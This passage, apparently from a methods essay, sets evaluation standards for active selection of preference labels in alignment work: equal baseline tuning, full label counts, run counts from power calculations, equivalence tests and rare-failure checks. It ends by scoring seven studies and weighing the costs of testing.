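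McEwen and colleagues call a study "budget-complete" only if it counts the labels used to check the model as well as those used to train it. Few if any of the 164 studies they reviewed meet this standard. They treat repeated random baselines as the minimum evidence for any gain. They also ask for learning curves, results for each species and the expert time spent.

These groups agree that the random baseline needs the same care as the method under test, but they disagree about how much tuning that takes. Munjal and colleagues searched a grid of settings. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* tuned only the learning rate, the weight decay and the augmentation, once per experiment, and generally got more accurate models. In one comparison with an earlier study, this light tuning helped about as much as having five times as many labels. Ji and colleagues would fix the learning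 rate, because they expect that to leave the ranking of methods unchanged. That may be enough for ranking selection rules, but a saving factor also depends on how good the random baseline is.

They also differ on whether a project needs a validation set as large as the one in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*. Munjal and colleagues tried validation sets of 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 images on CIFAR-100. With 20,000 training labels, random sampling reached 49.8%, 49.1% and 48.4% accuracy respectively. A larger set did not improve accuracy there, and if validation labels count towards the budget, a smaller set is better.

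Studies disagree on how much batch size matters. Beck and colleagues found almost no difference between batches of 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000, while Ji and colleagues found that batch size changed the ranking of methods. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* found that smaller batches overcame BALD's poor performance on CIFAR-100 when labels were few, but did little for the other rules. Researchers can't assume that a result at one batch size holds at another, particularly with a small labeling budget.

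### A list for alignment studies

Most of the following standards come from this work, with changes for preference labels and chatbots.

1. A random arm with the same model, the same training and equal tuning effort. If researchers try 20 equally good settings for their own method and keep the best run, it will on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the typical run. With a standard deviation of one point, that is a lead of almost two points from luck alone.

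2. Cheap informed baselines, such as one comparison per prompt, random pairs without near-duplicates, or equal numbers of prompts from each topic. Another option is to get more out of the same labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on 500 preference labels and used it to label more data. Ordinary DPO needed between 1,000 and 2,500 real labels to match the result. That is a saving factor of 2 to 5 without any active selection.

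3. Several datasets and label budgets, including budgets of a few hundred labels, where selection often fails. At least one dataset should be new to the method.

4. Published learning curves for both arms, with the numbers behind them. A reader can then work out the saving at whatever quality a project needs, instead of relying on the level the researchers chose to report.

5. A count of all labels, including those for tuning, validation and testing, and those that trained any borrowed reward model. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, examined existing ways to estimate an actively trained classifier's performance without a separate evaluation set, and found none that was reliable.

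6. Human time, measured on selected and random items in the same session, because selected items may take longer to label.

7. A judge other than the annotator. If an annotator prefers long answers and also grades the finished model, a method that finds this preference sooner will look more efficient, even if users dislike long answers.

8. A test on a successor model. Human labels often outlast the model that selected them, so researchers should train a newer base model on both the selected and the random labels. McEwen and colleagues also advise recording the selection rule with the dataset, so that later users know how the sample is skewed.

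### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose researchers run each method n times, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

runs per method ≈ 16σ²/δ²

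Munjal and colleagues measured σ at between 1 and 2.5 points. Detecting a one-point gain takes 16 runs per method at the low end of that range and 100 at the high end. According to the formula, three runs per method can detect only gaps above 2.3σ. This is optimistic because the formula treats σ as known. If researchers have to estimate σ from the same six runs, the gap must be about 3σ.

The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the claimed saving. If the older fit for reward models uses natural logarithms, a saving factor of 1.5 corresponds to only 0.6 points of accuracy, and detecting it takes about 43 runs per method at σ = 1. A factor of 3 corresponds to 1.6 points, and detecting it takes six runs per method. Theory predicts modest savings for preference labels, so confirming them takes many runs.

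Researchers can reduce the number of runs by giving every method the same random seeds, as Ji and colleagues advise, which allows paired tests. If paired results have a correlation of 0.5, half as many runs are enough. Regularization can also reduce the number of runs by making results vary less. In one of Munjal and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the standard deviation from 1.58 points to 0.6, which would cut the runs needed to detect a one-point gain from 40 to 6.

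More runs can't make up for a small test set, because the same sampling error affects every run. If two reward models disagree on 10% of comparisons, detecting a one-percentage-point difference in their accuracy takes about 7,800 test labels.

### What can a negative result show?

An experiment that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. To show that selection has no useful benefit, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference too small to matter, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the true difference between selection and random sampling. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, the methods are equivalent for practical purposes. If the only question is whether selection is worth using, the upper end of the interval for its advantage over random sampling only has to be below the margin.

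Oh and colleagues report enough detail to try this. The table covers one of their models, Qwen3-1.7B, on harmlessness prompts, with three runs per method. The intervals are calculated from the averages and standard deviations they report.

| Annotator | Random pairs | Selected pairs | 90% interval for selection's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 97.9% | 96.7% | −3.6 to +1.2 points |
| Skywork (a stronger reward model) | 60.9% | 61.5% | −3.9 to +5.1 points |
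| Beaver | 60.2% | 60.5% | −9.2 to +9.8 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | −20.6 to −16.8 points |

With a margin of two points, the DeBERTa result rules out a useful gain from this selection rule, and the GPT-5-mini result shows that the rule did real harm. The other two results are inconclusive. The Beaver averages are almost identical, but they are compatible with selection being nine points better or worse.

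If selection makes no difference, a study needs about 12σ²/Δ² runs per method for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of Δ. With σ = 1, that is 12 runs for a one-point gain. On the reward-model curve above, a saving factor of 1.2 corresponds to a gain of only 0.27 points, which would take about 165 runs per method to rule out. Negative results on preference data can therefore rule out large savings much more easily than small ones, though a project with expensive annotators might still want the small savings.

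### Rare failures and general ability

Average quality can hide the failures that oversight is meant to prevent. Suppose one prompt in 200 is about drug overdoses and a model gives dangerous answers to all of them. Its average score would fall by only half a point, and detecting that drop would take 64 runs per method at σ = 1. A separate test of 50 overdose questions would reveal the problem in a single run.

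Failures that occur in only a small share of responses take larger tests to detect. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 responses from each model. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 responses, testers need about 3,000 responses with no failures. An automated judge could screen most of these responses, but people would have to check some of its verdicts.

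These tests could strengthen the case for active selection. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* predicts the greatest benefit where a class's importance doesn't match its frequency, as with a rare but dangerous type of prompt. But the evidence from image classification is mixed. Munjal and colleagues made some CIFAR-100 classes much rarer than others in the starting set and still found no consistent advantage over random sampling. An alignment study should report results separately for each serious type of failure, as McEwen and colleagues ask wildlife projects to do for each species.

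A method should also leave the model's general ability intact. The method with the higher win rate may preserve less of that ability, even without a collapse. With GPT-5-mini as the annotator on harmlessness prompts, random pairs gave higher win rates on all three of Oh and colleagues' models, but selected pairs left accuracy on general tests 0.2 to 1.1 points higher. A study should report both measures, because they can favor different methods.

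A claim of "no loss of ability" is a negative result, so it also needs a margin. With Beaver as the annotator, Qwen3-1.7B's general accuracy changed by an average of +0.02 points with random pairs and −0.58 with selected pairs, but the random runs varied four times as much. As a result, three runs are enough to rule out a loss of more than one point at 95% confidence for the selected pairs, but not for the random ones.

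### How the alignment studies score

The table scores seven of the main studies on the standards that differ most between them.

| Study | Random arm with the same training | Cheap informed baseline | Labels from people | Judge separate from the annotator | Most important gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Yes | No | Yes | Held-out human labels | Too few runs to detect a small gain |
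| Melo and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | Held-out human labels | Validation labels not counted |
| Oh and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Only for general ability | One selection rule and one label budget |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Labels behind the borrowed reward model not counted |
| Singhal and colleagues | In one control | No | No | Yes | Fair control only on the smallest model |
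| Asghari and colleagues | Nearly | No | No | No | No figure for the gain from selection alone |
| Krause and Chang | No | No | Yes | Held-out expert labels | No expert labels on random ads |

None of the seven studies timed people on both selected and random items, and none used one language model to collect labels and then trained its successor on them. Melikidze and colleagues come closest to the second standard, because they used an ensemble of small networks to choose the pairs and then trained a separate language model on them.

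No study meets every standard, but some shortcomings matter more than others. Asghari and colleagues mention no repeat runs or error bars. That is a minor problem for their tenfold saving over offline RLHF, since chance is unlikely to produce a difference that large. It matters more for the smaller difference between their two online methods, the only comparison that isolates the effect of selection. They also developed all four methods by trial and error without saying how much effort each received, and they chose not to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

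For Krause and Chang, by contrast, more runs would not help, because the random arm itself is missing.

### Can anyone afford these tests?

Researchers who train large models may object that they can't run every experiment 16 times. Munjal and colleagues ran their own ImageNet experiments only once because of the computing required, and *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* used three seeds. It also wouldn't make sense to spend more on proving a saving than the saving is worth.

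For small language models, the computing is affordable. If each cycle that Oh and colleagues timed covers 64 labels, a run takes about 31 processor hours with selection and 1.6 with random pairs. Sixteen runs of each would take about 530 hours, or $2,100 at $4 an hour. Because random runs use so much less processor time, 10 runs with selection and 44 with random pairs would give the same precision in about 380 hours.

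Human labels are the larger expense. Each selection run picks different pairs, so 16 runs with 5,000 labels each could require up to 80,000 judgements. A shared preference pool would avoid most of this expense. People would label perhaps 30,000 comparisons once, with the time recorded for each, and every research group could then reveal only the labels its method selected. At $1 per label, the pool would cost $30,000. Testing on a second, hidden pool would show which methods had overfit to the first.

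A fixed pool can't test methods that need labels on the current model's responses, and these include the methods with the largest claimed savings. Studies of these methods would still need a simulated annotator for most of their runs, with a smaller human experiment to check the results.

Researchers can also test a smaller grid. One training run covers every label budget on the learning curve, and several judges can grade the same finished model, so adding budgets or judges doesn't require more runs. With four datasets and three models, four runs per combination make 48 runs per method. That is enough to detect an average gain of about 0.6σ if the gain is similar across combinations. Four runs give little information about any single combination, but Gonsior and colleagues found that a small sample of runs spread across many settings could recover most of the full ranking.

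For the largest models, a developer could run the full comparison on small models and then make a few paired runs at full size. The full-size runs are needed because at least one selection rule lost its advantage as models grew. A few would be enough to reveal a big change in the saving, and the developer could report the confidence interval instead of a single saving factor.

Wildlife researchers have started to share the cost of comparing selection rules. In 2026, McEwen's group organised a public challenge in which every team tested its rule on the same animal recordings, with the same budget and scoring. The latest version of the challenge's software reports annotation and computing costs alongside accuracy. It can also choose which test examples experts should label, so that labelling the test set counts against the budget too.
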